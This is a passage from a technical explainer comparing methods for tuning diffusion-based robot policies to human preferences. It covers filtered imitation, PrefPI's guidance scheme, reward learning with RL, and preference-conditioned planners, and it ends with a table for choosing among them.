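Imitation works best when the policy already does what the user wants fairly often. If the arm passes on the left in half of its attempts, 50 attempts give about 25 good examples, and training on them should make the arm pass on the left most of the time. If it goes left in only 2% of attempts, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 will go left. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about diffusion models in general. Selecting good samples helps only if they are already reasonably likely, whereas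 RL can change the model to produce more of them.

Filtered imitation also makes no use of what went wrong in the discarded attempts, which may be why it did worse than direct training in the GR00T experiment. Filtering can discard a good grasp because the attempt as a whole failed, but people comparing segments can still favour the segment that contains it.

### Guiding a policy beyond its own best attempts

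PrefPI, from Rho and colleagues, starts with filtered imitation and then exaggerates what it has learned. In each round, the current policy makes 30 to 50 attempts, and the program or user selects the preferred 40% of the successful ones. One network then trains in two modes. The preferred mode imitates the selected attempts, and the ordinary mode imitates all successful attempts collected so far. When the robot acts, it combines the two noise predictions at every denoising step:

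$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}}=\epsilon_{\text{ordinary}}+w\left(\epsilon_{\text{preferred}}-\epsilon_{\text{ordinary}}\right)$$

Image generators use the same technique, called classifier-free guidance, to follow text prompts more closely. With $w=0$ the robot behaves as usual, and with $w=1$ it imitates the selected attempts. Rho and colleagues used $w=5$ with PI0.5, a vision-language-action model whose flow-matching component predicts velocities instead of noise.

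Suppose the arm normally carries the cup at an average height of 10 cm, and the attempts the user selects average 11 cm. If the network represents both as bell curves of the same width, guidance with $w=5$ moves the average to $10+5\times(11-10)=15$ cm. The robot then makes new attempts around that height, the user selects the highest, and the process repeats.

The accompanying proof guarantees only that a larger $w$ can't lower the average quality of the attempts, as judged by the user. Selecting 40% of attempts can make any one kind of attempt at most 2.5 times as common as before, and it can't create new kinds. With exact distributions, guidance would only make the best of the policy's existing behaviour more common. The jump to 15 cm relies on the network extending the trend beyond its data, which is useful if the trend continues safely but otherwise risky.

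### A comparison with equal numbers of labels

Rho and colleagues compared PrefPI with FDPP, DSRL, filtered imitation and a stabilised version of direct training on simulated manipulation tasks. In each round, every method received new labels on 50 attempts showing its latest behaviour. The results are averages over five seeds.

DSRL leaves the diffusion policy frozen and uses RL to choose the starting noise for each denoising chain. If some starting noise leads the arm left and some leads it right, DSRL can learn to pick the noise that leads left. It needs no new network to generate actions, but it can only choose among actions the frozen policy already produces.

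The researchers tested preferences for behaviour the policy already showed by stopping pretraining at about 50% success on three tasks and preferring successful attempts to failures. They also tested preferences for behaviour it didn't show: a can landing further to one side, faster completion, and a wider detour on the way to a cube.

| Method | Wanted behaviour present | Wanted behaviour absent |
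|---|---|---|
| PrefPI | Joint best overall | Largest change on two of three tasks |
| Filtered imitation | Joint best overall, slightly ahead on two tasks | Little change |
| Direct training | Behind the best two | Clear change, but always smaller than PrefPI's |
| FDPP | Far behind | Larger detour and higher success than PrefPI on one task, no real gain in speed |
| DSRL | Behind the best two | Little change |

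FDPP's poor result in the first group seems at odds with the theory that reward learning needs fewer labels. Rho and colleagues suggest that 50 labelled attempts per round were too few to train an accurate reward network, and that RL then amplified its errors. FDPP also made 50 more attempts in each round for its RL updates, so it used about twice as much interaction as PrefPI. Its win on the detour task shows that this can help when the reward is easy to learn and the policy has to move far from its usual behaviour.

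The result for direct training is harder to interpret. The stabilised loss caps the influence of rejected behaviour so tightly that the policy mostly learns to imitate the preferred attempts, and a looser cap might have moved the policy further or made it collapse. Results from an independent group would also help, since PrefPI's developers implemented all the rival methods. They did make a serious effort to give those methods a fair chance, for instance by retraining the reward networks for FDPP and DSRL every round, because a network trained only on the original behaviour might score the new behaviour inaccurately.

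### Gains on a real arm and losses in reliability

PrefPI produced large changes with few labels on a real robot arm that puts a cube on a plate. The researchers first trained PI0.5 on 100 demonstrations because it never succeeded at the task without them.

- **Speed:** the average time per attempt fell from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds after 150 labelled attempts.
- **Height:** the cube's maximum height rose from 10.7 to 19.8 cm after 150 labelled attempts, but only to 20.4 cm after another 150.
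- **Throwing:** the arm learned to throw the cube about 4.5 times as far.

Success stayed above 90% in most rounds. The drawbacks were clearer in simulation, where strong guidance lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points on the benchmark tasks with PI0.5. About half of the total change came in the early rounds, when success was mostly above 90%, so stopping early would often be a good compromise. On the cube-lifting detour, where FDPP did better, PrefPI's success fell to about 30%.

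Rho and colleagues trace these losses to too little variation in the initial policy. On the cube-lifting task, the initial policy's detour averaged 1.90 cm and varied between attempts by only 0.02 cm, so the selected attempts hardly differed from the others. To test this explanation, they trained two policies on demonstrations of carrying a bowl at an average height of 15 cm. Heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one set of demonstrations and from 14 to 16 cm in the other. PrefPI reached about 24 cm with the wider range and kept success above 85%, but with the narrower range it reached 20 cm and success fell to about 50%.

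Before collecting labels, developers can run the policy a few dozen times and check how much the quantity the user cares about varies. If it barely varies, a handful of more varied demonstrations should help more than extra rounds of comparison.

### Choosing the preference when the robot acts

The methods compared above build one preference into the policy. Some diffusion models instead take the preference as an input, much as the user-conditioned policies take the user, so the preference can change without retraining.

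In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked online annotators to compare clips of simulated robots on attributes such as speed, stride and how human the movement looked. They trained a network on these comparisons to rate each attribute of a whole trajectory between 0 and 1, then used it to label a large dataset. A diffusion model trained on the labelled data generates plans for the attribute values a user requests. Before the robot moves, the rating network selects the plan closest to the request. The learned ratings thus serve as a reward, but the method uses no RL. They report that the method matched requested behaviour better than the alternatives on simulated locomotion tasks.

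*Regularized Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Task Preference Alignment* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) replaces named attributes with a learned vector. The method places preferred trajectories close to an ideal vector for each task and the others farther away. The diffusion model then generates trajectories to match that vector. Such models often fail to use part of their input, so an extra loss rewards trajectories from which another network can recover the vector.

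On nine simulated locomotion datasets with scripted labels, this method averaged 71.6, compared with 50.4 for imitation and 65.7 for learning a reward and then applying RL. RL with the true rewards scored higher, at 81.6. On five manipulation tasks that the diffusion model hadn't trained on, this method succeeded in 36% of attempts and the best alternative in 20%. It still needed recordings of those tasks to learn their ideal vectors.

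*Flow to Better* also generates preferred trajectories, and Luu and colleagues group it with AlignDiff as a two-stage planning method. These methods are more complicated than a policy that outputs the next action chunk because they plan whole trajectories. They suit a robot whose users often change their preferences, provided that the dataset contains enough varied behaviour to match those preferences.

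### Which method to try first

A reward network is more useful if developers can reuse it. FDPP's network scores states, so developers could also use it to evaluate another policy on the same task, choose among candidate plans or flag bad attempts after deployment. It should remain reliable only while the new behaviour resembles what annotators saw. A directly trained policy also contains an implied reward, but that reward is hard to reuse because it omits a term that depends only on the state and, for a diffusion policy, relies on noisy likelihood estimates.

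The amount of safe interaction is usually the tightest limit on a real robot. Developers with a good simulator can run thousands of attempts and use RL to find behaviour that nobody recorded. Without one, it makes sense to start with filtered imitation, which needs few resources and shows how well a policy can learn from the preferred examples alone, and to add the rejected examples to training only if that improves the result. The quantities in this table are rough guides from the experiments, not thresholds.

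| Labels available | Safe new attempts | Wanted behaviour | Reuse the reward? | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few dozen ranked attempts | Few or none | Common | No | Filtered imitation |
| Thousands of pairs, including informative failures | Few or none | Present | No | Direct training with continued imitation and a limit on the rejected term |
| 30 to 50 ranked attempts per round | A few hundred, supervised | Rare or absent, but attempts vary in the right direction | No | PrefPI, stopping when success starts to fall |
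| About 1,000 comparisons, with more as behaviour changes | Thousands, in a good simulator | Rare or absent | Yes, or RL is affordable anyway | Reward learning plus RL |
| Human takeovers | Supervised attempts | Absent until the person supplies it | No | Imitation of the corrections, then direct training on the same pairs |
| Comparisons on several attributes | None | Present in a large, varied dataset | Yes, for changing requests | A model that takes the preference as input |
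| Any number | None | Absent | Either | New demonstrations before any preference training |
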